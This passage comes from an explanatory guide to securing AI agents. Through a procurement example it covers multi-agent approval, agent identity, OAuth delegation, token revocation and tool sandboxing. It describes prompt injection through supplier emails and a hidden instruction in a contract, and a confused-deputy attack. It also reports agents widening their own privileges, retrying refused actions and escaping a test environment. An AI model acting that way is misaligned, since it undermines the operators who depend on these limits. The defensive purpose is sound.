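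Careful approval of every call would be the best option if the company could afford it. At three minutes per call, reviewing 400 calls a day would take 20 hours, or the work of two and a half full-time reviewers. The reviewers would probably also tire.

Selective approval still leaves all 380 routine faults to other controls. That is acceptable only if those faults do little harm and can be reversed. A saved note with a false account number looks routine but may be harmful and hard to reverse. The company therefore needs to review its list of high-impact actions regularly, using the faults it finds among the routine calls.

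### Approval by several agents

For actions between the two extremes, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend approval by several agents. High-stakes actions should have a person's approval as well. Using agents would reduce the number of requests people have to review, and boredom would not make the agents less careful. The value of the advice depends on whether the agents make different mistakes.

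If each agent misses 10% of faulty actions and their mistakes are independent, two agents both miss 1% and three all miss 0.1%. But if half of each agent's misses come from a weakness they all share, they will all miss the same 5% of faulty actions, however many agents the company adds. Two agents would then both miss about 5.3%, so adding a third helps very little. All three would still miss about 5.0%, roughly fifty times the rate if their mistakes were independent.

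Agents built on the same model are prone to the same errors. They were trained on the same data, so they are likely to accept the same false statements. They may also read the same hostile text, and an injection that works on one will often work on the others. If the second agent reads a summary by the first, it may miss the detail that should have raised suspicion. Three copies of the procurement agent would probably all have accepted the supplier's claim that it had changed banks.

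ASD's ACSC and its partners warn elsewhere in the joint guidance that one compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms" to spread false information, and that agents can accept another agent's invented output as true. They also describe several agents approving payments together, with nobody able to establish afterwards which one caused an error. A company that uses agents as approvers should therefore record each agent's decision and the information it had.

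Using models from different developers should help, though their training data may overlap. Giving the second agent different information and a narrower question probably matters more. For example, it could check only whether the finished order matches the manager's request, without seeing the supplier's emails or the first agent's reasoning.

The manufacturer can measure how independent its two agents are by giving both the same 100 faulty orders. If each agent misses 10 and their errors are independent, about one order should get past both. If eight get past both, the second agent adds very little, because it catches only two of the 10 orders that the first misses.

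Even with a good result, the company should use this kind of approval only for questions that need judgement and where a wrong answer would do little harm. The company could use it, for example, to check whether "sixty safety helmets" matches an order for three cartons of twenty, since the worst outcome is a return shipment. It should check account numbers against the supplier register with a simple database lookup, which wouldn't make the same errors as the model.

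## Giving each agent its own identity

Accounting software can apply a rule to the procurement agent only if it can identify which calls come from that agent. This requires the agent to have a credential that nobody else uses.

### What a borrowed password hides

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's software is to give it somebody's password. According to NIST, this had become common by August 2026, and people were giving agents both personal and work credentials. Installing an agent on an employee's computer, where it runs under her account, has much the same effect.

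Suppose the warehouse manager gives the procurement agent her password, and an order for 6,000 helmets goes out under her name. She may have typed two extra zeros, the agent may have misread a note, or somebody may have found the password in the agent's settings file. The log doesn't show which happened, so she could blame the agent for her own fraud, or the company could blame her for the agent's mistake. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it. NIST says financial transactions and the sharing of health information depend on it.

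The company also can't shut out the agent without changing the password, which locks out the manager too.

A key shared by several agents causes a similar problem. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (March 2026) describes an invoice agent that, after a prompt injection, alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments through a shared technical account. An investigator would learn which account made the payments, but not which program had used it.

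*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) notes that one agent can switch between working independently and acting for a user. It concludes that agents need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails.

### From registration to retirement

Enrolment starts with a registry, the company's master list of its agents. The Coalition for Secure AI wants each entry to list the agent's identifier and version, the credentials its running copies may use, its status, its risk tier and its owner's contact details. A registry won't include agents that staff set up without telling anyone, so the first phase of the Coalition's adoption plan includes a search for agents already in use.

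The Coalition does not specify what an owner must do. For the procurement agent, the head of purchasing is probably a better owner than the engineer who installed it, because she can tell whether a strange order is legitimate and has the authority to stop the agent. If she leaves, the company should suspend the agent until someone else agrees to own it.

Next, the agent needs a short-lived credential. In the Coalition for Secure AI's workflow, the system that builds the software signs the finished version, and the deployment system requests an identity for it. A secrets manager, a protected store for keys and passwords, supplies the credential when the agent starts. Developers never put the credential in the software package, where anyone with a copy could read it.

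Someone who steals a credential at a random moment can use it, on average, for half its lifetime. That is thirty minutes for a credential that lasts an hour and six months for one that lasts a year. If ten copies of an agent each need a new credential every hour, that is 240 credentials a day, so software has to issue them.

A high-risk agent should also prove which code it is running before it receives a credential. After that, the Coalition for Secure AI requires an identity check at every step in a chain of calls and again at the final tool or database, whereas older systems often check a user once and then trust the whole session. For each draft payment, the accounting system would therefore verify the procurement agent's identity and separately decide whether to allow the draft. If the checking service fails, a highly capable agent must stop or hand over to a person.

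When the company no longer needs the agent, it revokes the identity and all tokens, erases the private keys and cancels any access the agent passed on. It marks the registry entry as retired but keeps the logs, since a supplier may dispute an order months later.

The Coalition is more lenient than the joint guidance, which calls for every agent to have its own cryptographic keys. The Coalition tolerates narrowly limited service accounts or API keys for older systems and simple, low-risk agents, provided the company replaces the keys often. An API key is a secret string that anyone can copy and present, so a company that follows the six agencies literally could not use this exception. The exception seems reasonable for an agent that looks up public questions and answers, but it would not cover the procurement agent, because the Coalition puts financial operations in its highest risk class.

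### How a running program gets a credential

When a program starts unattended, no one is there to type a password, and anyone who can read a file can use a password stored in it. Workload identity removes the need for that password because the infrastructure the program runs on confirms its identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests one such scheme for agents, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), along with SPIRE, a program that implements it.

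With SPIRE, an administrator writes a rule that describes the procurement agent, for example as a process running from an approved software package under a certain system account. A central server then verifies each machine, perhaps with a signed document from the cloud provider, and a small helper program runs on every machine that passes.

When the procurement agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper without presenting any secret. The helper uses the operating system to identify the process making the request, then checks it against the administrator's rule. If it matches, the agent gets a short-lived credential, which the helper renews automatically.

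The credential is often a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. The name combines the company's domain with the program's role, such as "invoice agent". The program keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign part of the exchange that opens each connection. The accounting system checks the signature against the certificate, so a thief who copies only the certificate can't impersonate the program.

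SPIFFE can also issue tokens, which a thief can reuse until they expire. For access tokens in general, NIST recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the program signs each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

This protection depends on the administrator's rule. If the rule accepts any process under a given system account, another program under that account can get the procurement agent's name. The problem is worse on an employee's laptop, where the agent and everything else she runs may share her account. NIST suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container, which limits what they can reach.

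### What attestation adds

Attestation is evidence about what a program is and where it is running, provided by something other than the program itself. SPIRE's check of the process is a limited form of attestation. For agents that need more assurance, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a signed manifest that lists the code's version, cryptographic hash and signer. A company can also require the model's name, version and provider.

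If the software doesn't match the manifest, the company blocks the agent from high-impact actions and starts revoking its access. Without this check, an attacker could replace the approved model and the agent would keep its old credentials.

The strongest version uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter what runs there. The hardware measures the loaded code, creates a key pair inside the protected area and signs a statement linking the key pair to the measurement. An attestation service checks that statement and issues a short-lived credential. Altered code produces a different measurement, so it gets no credential.

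A company that uses a model on another company's servers can't measure the model, so it depends on the provider to report the version truthfully. Even perfect attestation would not have stopped the false-invoice fraud, because the approved code was running the approved model and the false information came in an email. The manufacturer should probably spend its money on a registry and short-lived certificates first. A bank that fears tampering by its own administrators has more reason to pay for protected hardware.

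### What counts as one agent

In their February paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie an identity to hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The Coalition for Secure AI allows an identity for each model, each function or each running copy, depending on the case. It is not entirely consistent, since it calls an agent's identity "short-lived" in one place and "persistent" in another.

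Suppose the vendor updates the procurement agent overnight, and the next day the agent starts ten copies to clear a backlog of invoices.

| What gets the identity | After the overnight update | With ten copies running |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A new model counts as a new agent, but a change to the surrounding code goes unnoticed | All ten share one identity with every other agent built on that model |
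| The exact software version | Every change creates a new agent, and somebody has to grant its permissions again | All ten share one identity |
| The job, such as "procurement agent" | Identity and permissions carry over, even if the new version behaves differently | All ten share one identity |
| The running copy | Each restarted copy has a new identity, with no link to the old one unless a registry records it | Each has its own identity, so the company can stop one and leave nine running |

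No single row is good enough, but the Coalition's "agent card" suggests a way to combine them. The card is a record of an agent's code, configuration and policy, and each running copy derives its own identity from it. The manufacturer can register the job as the agent, list the approved versions under it, and give every running copy a credential that identifies both the job and the version.

After the update, the agent's registry entry and owner stay the same, but the new version gets no credentials until somebody approves it. If one of the ten copies drafts a payment to the wrong account, the company can revoke that copy's credential alone. If the fault is in the new version, the company can block all ten with one rule.

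A sub-agent that only summarises text for its parent can reasonably appear in the logs as part of the parent. It needs its own identity once it calls other systems. Separate identities are also useful when one sub-agent reads supplier email and another drafts payments, because the company can then deny the payment tool to the sub-agent that reads email, which may contain hostile text.

The Coalition for Secure AI also describes a "crew" pattern, in which agents that work together share a service account. This seems to conflict with its own advice to eliminate shared accounts. The crew would bring back the shared-key problem unless each member also had its own identifier in the logs.

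### NIST's identity project

The February paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products. Booth and colleagues proposed to show how existing identity standards apply to agents inside an organisation. They suggested three possible uses for the agents: helping office staff, analysing security data, and developing and deploying software.

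Besides SPIFFE, the candidate standards included OAuth, which governs how systems issue access tokens, and OpenID Connect, which uses OAuth to confirm who has logged in. They also included the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), which can create and remove an agent's accounts across many systems at once. Retiring an agent this way would be much more reliable than using a manual checklist.

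The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST used public comments on the paper for its August post on the old mistakes that new agent deployments repeat. NIST's main advice in the post was to compare current identity practices with existing standards before adding agents, because agents will enlarge any gaps.

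The August post also pointed to draft advice on managing tokens, and on 15 September NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the next post in the series, followed on 27 October and turned from bad habits to the design of identity systems for agents. Auditors and people drafting contracts can rely less on a blog post than on a formal NIST publication, and the demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November, nine months after the concept paper. Companies that enrol agents now have to work out the details themselves.

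### Whether existing standards are enough

NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI both want to build on current identity systems. The Coalition acknowledges that these systems assume long-lived users and broad roles, which suit agents badly. It recommends adding agent records, owners and risk tiers to the directories companies already run, and advises against a separate identity system for agents. A separate system would give the manufacturer two places to revoke access, and someone would eventually forget to revoke it in one of them.

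Hushmesh, a company that has worked on the problem for several years, argued for a new architecture in a comment on NIST's post. It said that a valid credential doesn't show what the agent holding it depends on. Suppose the procurement agent asks a supplier's agent for a delivery date, and that agent asks a freight company's agent. The manufacturer now depends on the administrators, key stores and cloud accounts of both companies, but sees only the supplier's credential. Hushmesh wants cryptographic identifiers that link agents to the people, organisations and authority behind them, so that others can verify those dependencies.

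This is the best argument for starting again, though the company making it has an interest in the answer. Businesses already accept hidden dependencies whenever they trust a partner's website certificate. A cryptographic link could show who runs the supplier's key store, but not how well. Agents do make these chains of dependencies longer, and they may form new ones without anyone deciding to.

SpruceID, which sells digital credential technology, asked that NIST's demonstration compare OAuth with credential-based designs on security, scalability and operating cost. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the case for using a new architecture across company boundaries is plausible but unproven.

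Inside one company, deployment is probably the bigger obstacle. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the fine-grained answers that agents and their users expect from identity systems and what organisations have deployed. If the manufacturer's accounting package accepts only a username and password, it can't use a SPIFFE certificate directly. The company could put a gateway in front of the package to check the agent's certificate, record the agent's name and hold the password so that the agent never sees it.

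Large organisations also have trouble establishing the identity of AI agents. In August, Doug Cossa said the US government did not yet have a unified system for doing so across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Agents that belong to a customer

Consumer agents are harder to identify because the business they deal with controls neither the agents nor their credentials. Suppose a self-employed builder gives a shopping agent his password for the helmet supplier's website and asks it to buy one helmet. The supplier sees an ordinary customer log in. It can't look the agent up in a registry or check its code. If forty helmets arrive and the builder denies ordering them, the supplier can't tell whether he or the agent made the mistake.

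Part of the difficulty is that many such agents operate websites through the screen. A program that connects through an API can receive a token limited to certain actions, but an agent that clicks through web pages can do whatever the logged-in customer can. South and colleagues say that these agents bypass API-based authorisation entirely, and fear that websites will lock down the open web unless agents can authenticate themselves reliably.

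The Coalition for Secure AI describes two ways for a website to recognise an outside agent. The first is a registry that lists known agents and their keys, as in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. This gives strong assurance, but every agent must enrol beforehand, and whoever runs a popular registry could gain considerable power over which agents can shop.

In the second, the agent attaches a signed, short-lived statement of its identity and purpose to each request, and the website checks the signature against published keys. The agent does not need to enrol beforehand, but the website still has to decide whose signatures to trust. For unknown agents, the Coalition recommends cautious defaults such as read-only access.

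Both methods depend on the agent identifying itself. If websites give identified agents less access than people, customers have a reason to keep sharing passwords. NIST says that the secure option also has to be the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, whose standards let people log in without passwords, is looking at authenticators for agents that are bound to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's first project, so official guidance on them may take a while.

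In the meantime, the supplier can use checks that work whether a person or an agent places the order. It could ask customers to confirm unusually large orders or new delivery addresses through the FIDO login on their own phones, a step that a shopping agent with only a password can't complete.

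## Passing authority from people to agents and limiting it

A certificate identifies the procurement agent to the accounting system, but it doesn't show who asked for the payment or how much that person was willing to spend. To show both, the company needs delegation, in which one principal lets another act on its behalf within stated limits.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that logs in with a warehouse manager's password impersonates her. Under delegation, the agent's token identifies both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it. South and colleagues consider this difference critical because the two identities link every action to both a person and a program.

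With two names, a system can also apply two sets of limits. An agent that may only create drafts still can't approve payments when it works for a buyer who may approve up to £5,000.

The Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations. It also separates the rights an agent uses on someone's behalf from the rights it holds itself. The procurement agent needs a few rights of its own, for example to check the mailbox overnight when nobody has asked it to, but the company should keep these to a minimum. If the agent can draft any payment under its own name, it can bypass a buyer's spending limit by leaving the buyer's name out of the request.

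### How OAuth grants limited access

OAuth 2.0 has been a finished standard since 2012, and people use it whenever they let one website read their calendar on another. A buyer in the purchasing department could use it to authorise the procurement agent as follows:

1. The agent sends the buyer's browser to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes.
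2. The buyer logs in there, so the agent never sees his password, and approves or refuses the list.
3. The server returns a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request. The accounting system checks the server's signature, the expiry time, whether the token is meant for this system, and whether the scopes cover the request.

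A scope is usually a fixed label such as "draft payments", which can't express a limit such as "up to £1,000, to this supplier". Several extensions fill such gaps. Those with an RFC number are finished specifications from the Internet Engineering Task Force.

| Extension | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Swaps one token for another, with separate fields for the person and the agent | Finished |
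| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Replaces the label with structured details, such as a sum and a payee | Finished |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (RFC 9449) | Ties a token to a private key, so a copy of the token alone is useless | Finished |
| Token revocation (RFC 7009) | Lets software ask the server to cancel a token before it expires | Finished |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the details of one request through a chain of internal systems | Still in development |

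In a token exchange, a program sends the server a token it already has and names the system it wants to call. The server returns a new token that keeps the buyer as the subject and records the program as the actor. If that program passes work to another program, the next exchange adds the new actor and keeps the earlier one.

A vendor that uses token exchange may still issue tokens that name no actor, which amounts to impersonation. The standard allows this, and it leaves the server's policy to decide whether the new token carries fewer permissions than the old one. The manufacturer should therefore ask to see a sample token rather than rely on the vendor's statement that it uses token exchange.

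With Transaction Tokens, a service inside the company records who started a job and with what parameters, then signs the record. Each system in the chain gets the same record, so a later program can't change a parameter, such as a payment amount, without being detected. In August 2026, NIST described the specification as one of several efforts to ensure that authority narrows as people and agents pass it on.

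Finished standards are not always available in products. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) asked reviewers of their December 2025 draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, how mature the products using newer protocols were and how many organisations had adopted them.

### Authority that can only shrink

An agent that delegates part of its job to another agent should hand over only the access that part needs. The Coalition for Secure AI says permissions should narrow at each step and must never exceed what the delegating principal has. It also wants organisations to set a maximum number of steps for delegation chains they control. They can't enforce a maximum on outside agents, so they should at least limit what they hand over to them and for how long.

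South and colleagues describe two ways to narrow the authority passed to an agent. With token exchange, a central server issues every new token, which keeps the policy in one place and makes tokens easier to revoke but adds a delay at each step. Token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. This suits loose networks of agents better, but a company has trouble revoking tokens it never saw. Inside one company, token exchange is probably the better choice.

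Suppose an £840 invoice for helmets arrives and the buyer logs in at 10:00. He lets the procurement agent draft payments of up to £1,000 in total to the helmet supplier's registered account until 10:15. He also has to let it read that supplier's contract, because the agent can't pass on access it doesn't have.

At 10:01 the agent asks a document sub-agent to find the agreed price, and the server issues a token for that job. At 10:05 the agent gets another token for the payment.

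| | Buyer's grant | Sub-agent's document token | Agent's payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Actor | Procurement agent | Document sub-agent, called by the procurement agent | Procurement agent |
| Accepted by | Authorisation server only | Contract repository only | Accounting system only |
| Permission | Draft payments of up to £1,000 in total to the registered account; read the contract | Read the contract | Draft one payment of up to £1,000 to the registered account |
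| Valid | 10:00 to 10:15 | 10:01 to 10:04 | 10:05 to 10:07, for one use |
| Longest use to a thief | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 minutes, or until the agent uses it |

Suppose the contract contains a hidden instruction to pay £950 to a different account. The sub-agent sends this request to the accounting system, which rejects it because the token is for the contract repository. The sub-agent then asks the authorisation server for a payment token, but the server rejects the request because read access can't be expanded to include payment access. If the sub-agent persuades the procurement agent to make the payment instead, the accounting system rejects it because the account is wrong, even though the sum is within the limit.

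Refusals like these are also useful warnings. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommended raising a security alert immediately when a system receives a token meant for another system.

Some refused requests will be legitimate, such as a request to pay a £1,040 invoice that includes a delivery charge, but the agent must not be able to raise the limit itself. South and colleagues suggest using an existing protocol, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends an approval request to the buyer's phone while the agent carries on with other work.

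The times in the last row apply to tokens that anyone who holds them can use. With proof of possession, a thief also needs the private key, but an attacker who controls the running agent can have the agent sign the requests.

A token's permissions matter at least as much as its lifetime. A thief who stole this payment token could only draft a payment to the company's own supplier. If the token were unrestricted, he could use a program that makes ten requests a second to draft 1,200 payments to himself in the same two minutes.

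To enforce the buyer's limit of £1,000 "in total", the authorisation server or the accounting system also has to record how much of the grant the agent has used. A signed token can't keep a running total because it doesn't change after the server issues it. Without that record, an agent that obtained two payment tokens from the same grant could draft payments totalling £2,000.

### The procurement scenario in the joint guidance

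In the procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a purchasing agent has broad access and handles procurement approvals by itself, and other agents trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits the agent's access. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to do things that an ordinary user could not. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.

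Different controls would have helped at different points.

| Point in the scenario | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation deploys the agent | Grant access for each task, with an expiry time | The attacker finds little standing access to inherit |
| Other agents start to trust it | Require a valid delegation with every request | The agent's name alone is no longer enough |
| The attacker takes over a tool | Give each tool a token that works only for that tool | The attacker can't reuse the agent's token elsewhere |
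| The attacker sends crafted requests | Check the authority of the person behind each request as well as the agent's | The payment and contract systems refuse what that person could not do |
| Investigators read the logs | Record both subject and actor | A payment that nobody requested stands out |

The check on crafted requests would have stopped the attack most reliably, because it works even when the attacker fully controls the agent's output. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a payment system that accepts a payment only if the caller is an invoice agent, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the sum is at most 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list and the risk score is below 70.

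But the rule depends on a user, and the agent in the scenario approves purchases by itself. An organisation that wants this protection has to either require a person to start each payment or limit the agent's own rights to a set sum and approved suppliers. The second option stops attackers from paying themselves, but still lets them order unwanted goods from an approved supplier.

The Coalition also warns that two agents can together do what neither could do alone. For example, one agent might be allowed to read confidential prices and another to send email outside the company. Even if authority shrinks each time it is passed on, the two agents can still leak the prices. The Coalition proposes marking an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data and blocking its access to external services until someone clears the mark. For this to work between two agents, any agent that receives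 the data must also be marked.

### Permissions checked only at start-up

A second scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrates the risk of checking permissions once and storing the decision. An agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without a thorough review and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps using the stored decisions to call sensitive account functions. From there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

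The agencies want a central service to verify identity and authorisation for each request, and a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. A signed token records an earlier decision, so a system that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it even if the buyer left the company five minutes ago. To follow the advice literally, the accounting system must also check with the central service that the permission still stands.

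That extra check slows every call. For contract searches, the manufacturer could reasonably rely on a token that lasts a few minutes and reserve the live check for payments and changes to supplier records.

### Agents that change their own privileges

These limits work only if the agent cannot change them. Under the joint guidance, organisations should stop agents from changing their own privileges or starting unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The safer reading is that an agent never changes its own privileges, and that every delegation it makes has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The wording could also be read as letting an agent widen its own access as long as it sets a timer and keeps a record.

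An agent might gain more access by editing the file that lists its permissions, creating a new API key or registering a second agent with broader rights, even if it has no tool designed for changing its permissions. The manufacturer should therefore remove any tool that lets the agent create accounts, keys or grants. It should also search for stray tokens like the one at PocketOS, which give an agent more access without any change of settings.

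### Late revocation and NIST's token guidelines

Cancelling a token is harder than issuing one. Many systems check tokens without contacting the server, so they can't detect when it has cancelled one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote that cutting off every access token linked to a user in such systems is extremely complicated, "if not technically impossible".

Their text was the draft of the guidelines that NIST completed with CISA in September 2026. According to *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026), the final version covers signing keys, token checks, lifetimes, revocation, logging and defences against the reuse of stolen tokens. Under the guidelines, cloud providers protect the signing keys and supply the security features, while customers have to configure those features and review permissions. NIST wrote the guidelines mainly for federal agencies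 and their cloud providers, but a co-author said that any organisation using tokens could draw on them, according to *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens* (gHale, 2026).

The NIST IR 8587 guidelines cover tokens in general, including those of people who log in to webmail. The final text also seems to cover AI agents. Second-hand study notes on a Taiwanese IT forum by sheryl (2026), *NIST IR 8587 權杖與身分聲明防護指引*, list them among the non-human identities for which NIST advises short lifetimes, narrow permissions and tokens tied to a particular endpoint.

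NIST's December draft recommended that access tokens last no more than an hour, with shorter lifetimes for riskier resources and single-use tokens as an option for high-risk applications. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends delegation tokens that last only seconds or minutes, and the joint guidance calls for credentials to expire when the job is done. The shorter periods make more sense for a payment agent, since the buyer's whole grant lasts only 15 minutes. A contract that sets a maximum token lifetime should take any NIST figure from the final text.

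Short token lifetimes give less protection if each new token gets a full lifetime of its own. If every agent in a chain can issue a 15-minute token just before its own expires, access granted at 10:00 could pass to a second agent at 10:15 and a third at 10:30, and the third agent's token would work until 10:45. The server should refuse any token that expires later than the one it came from.

When someone withdraws a grant early, the Coalition wants every delegation further down the chain to lapse. Systems would subscribe to revocation notices and stop accepting the affected tokens at once. The Coalition allows a short grace period for operations in progress, but favours faster revocation where the risk is high. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides a common format for such notices. South and colleagues called revocation "largely unsolved" in October 2025, especially for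 tokens whose permissions agents narrow without contacting a server. In its concept paper four months later, NIST was still asking how organisations should revoke agents' keys.

Access may remain even after a revocation command succeeds. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes a CISA test in which two organisations lacked mature procedures for revoking stolen tokens. In one case, the testers used a stolen refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens, to create a separate application credential. That credential still worked after the organisation's response, which had focused on the user's account.

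Wes recommends measuring how long it takes after the revocation command for the last system to refuse requests. The manufacturer can do this in an afternoon by having a test agent request harmless documents and draft one-penny payments, revoking the grant, and noting when each system stops accepting requests. If the accounting system takes 40 minutes, an attacker would have that long to act after the revocation.

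Revocation doesn't help much against forged tokens. NIST's guidelines cite an attack in which foreign actors used a single stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Someone with the signing key can write any sum, payee or expiry time into a token. The draft guidelines therefore required each key to work only for the smallest practical group of customers or systems, to limit what an attacker can reach with a stolen key.

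### When every token is valid but the purpose is lost

The most serious objection to these controls came from a reader of NIST's August post, who wrote that "every identity can be known and every individual authorization can be valid", but the organisation can still lose track of whether the agent is doing what somebody originally intended. An agent may switch tools, pass work to another agent or find a different route to its goal, and each step may be permitted.

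In the helmet purchase, the agent could pay the right supplier £840 at 10:06 for helmets that never arrive. The sum, account and time would all be within the buyer's limits, but he wanted helmets, and nothing in the token refers to delivery.

South and colleagues trace part of the problem to how people instruct agents. Clicking a button on an ordinary website gives clear consent to a particular action, but an agent that is forwarded a long email thread with the note "please sort this out" has to work out how much authority it has been given.

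One attempted remedy is to include the agent's purpose in the token. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an optional intent field, with values such as "process_invoice", that lets a system give an agent read-only access when its stated purpose doesn't require changes. This would stop an agent from editing a contract when it is supposed to be processing an invoice. It would not have stopped the false-invoice fraud, because that agent was processing an invoice. The field also gives little protection if the agent fills it in, since a manipulated agent can state an innocent purpose, so the software that took the buyer's request should set it.

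Binding authority to a single transaction limits it further. A rich authorisation request can specify one payee and one sum, and a transaction token can carry those details unchanged to the accounting system. But if the agent copies an account number from a criminal's email into the request and the buyer approves it, the resulting token will be valid and will authorise payment to the criminal. The request should therefore refer to the supplier's entry in a company register that the agent can't edit. Requiring separate approval for every small transaction would also bring back consent fatigue.

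ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands and integrity checks on task definitions. These can confirm that the buyer's instruction reached the agent unaltered, but not that the model interpreted it correctly. The agencies also suggest having a second agent compare new tasks with policy before the first agent starts them. This may catch some misunderstandings, but it is vulnerable to errors that the two models share.

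In another comment on NIST's post, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argued that a system should refuse a consequential action unless it can establish authority for that specific action. This is a sound default for payments, but someone must still define what counts as authority.

No token can contain everything a person meant, but companies can turn much of what they mean into conditions that ordinary software can check. If the accounting system requires a delivery record before it accepts a draft payment, the agent can't pay for missing helmets, even if it wrongly treats them as delivered. Where no such condition exists, the £1,000 limit at least caps the loss.

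This works poorly for open-ended jobs. "Find us a better helmet supplier" has no payee, sum or delivery to check, and any token broad enough to let the agent complete the whole job would also let it sign a bad contract. The company can instead give the agent read-only access and have it return with a proposal. If the buyer likes the proposal, he can grant authority for that one purchase.

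## Restricting and vetting the tools an agent uses

A token can limit the procurement agent to one supplier and £1,000, but only a check at the time of payment can confirm that the helmets arrived. The tool call is the last point at which ordinary software can stop a mistake before it affects another system.

### From a list of tools to a list of allowed calls

The manufacturer should start by listing all the functions the agent can call, which usually outnumber the products it connects to. A connector for the contract repository might offer search, read, edit, delete and share, but the agent needs only the first two. The manufacturer should remove the other three rather than tell the agent not to use them, because a hostile email can't make the model call a function that the scaffolding doesn't offer. It should also revoke the matching permissions in the repository itself, in case the agent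 finds another way in, as the PocketOS agent did.

The next step is to separate reading from writing. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest defined roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". If the system were buying helmets, the Reader would open supplier emails, the Actuator would create draft payments, and the Orchestrator would decide what happens next. Hostile text in an email could still reach the Actuator through the Reader, so the Reader should pass on only an invoice number, an amount and an account number, with no free text.

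The company then limits the arguments each tool accepts. A database tool that accepts any query can do anything its account permits, including deleting tables. An engineer can test a tool that only takes a supplier number and returns a contract price in an afternoon. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules and deny lists, but a deny list blocks only what somebody thought of beforehand. For payments and deletions, it is safer to list what the agent may do and refuse everything else.

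The agencies also recommend limiting how often an agent can call each tool, to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt attacks. If the agent normally drafts ten payments a day, a limit of twenty leaves room for a busy day and stops a runaway loop early.

### A policy for the payment tool

The remaining rules belong in a policy that software outside the model applies to every tool call. Suppose the procurement agent's payment tool takes four arguments: the supplier's company register number, the order number, the amount, and the account number printed on the invoice. The table shows the policy's results for a genuine helmet invoice and for the false one from the criminal who took over the supplier's mailbox.

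| Condition | Genuine invoice | False invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The caller is the procurement agent, with a valid grant from a buyer | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier is in the register | Yes | Yes |
| The amount exceeds neither the order nor what is left of the grant | Yes, £840 | Yes, £840 |
| The warehouse has recorded the delivery | Yes | Yes |
| The company has not already paid for the order | Yes | Yes |
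| The account on the invoice matches the register | Yes | **No** |
| Result | The tool creates a draft for the clerk to review | The tool refuses the call and alerts finance |

The tool takes the destination account from the register, so the agent never chooses where the money goes. The tool uses the account number printed on the invoice only for comparison. Without that comparison, a false invoice would result in a harmless payment to the real supplier, but finance would not learn that a criminal was reading the supplier's email. If the model mistakenly supplies the registered number instead of the printed one, the money still goes to the right account.

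When an agent's request is refused, the task should end and pass to a person. An agent that gets an error message may look for another way to reach its goal, such as trying variations on a refused payment. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise prioritizing the review of actions blocked by guardrails, since these may be the first sign of an attack.

The policy relies on the register and the delivery record, so the agent must not be able to change either. The policy also can't stop an employee from confirming a delivery that never came, so the person who confirms a delivery should not be the one who releases the money.

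### Isolating code and closing off the network

Restricting a tool to allowed arguments doesn't help much if the tool runs code, because every script is new. The procurement agent has no such tool, but its vendor might add one that writes short scripts to analyse spending. The company would then have to limit what scripts can reach, whatever they contain.

A reasonable arrangement is to run each script in a new virtual machine that contains only the file the script needs and has no credentials or network connection. Software outside the machine stops the script after a set time, collects the result and deletes the rest. A container starts faster but is a weaker barrier because it shares the core of its operating system with other programs. The result should still be treated as untrusted, because a script that processed a supplier's file may return text the supplier wrote.

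Tools that need a network connection should be able to reach only a short list of addresses. The list has to exclude sites where anyone can publish, even if the company trusts them, because an agent can leak information such as a contract price by posting it there. The company should also test the restriction by trying to reach an outside address from inside the agent's environment, because in July Anthropic's models got out of a test environment that its operators believed was closed.

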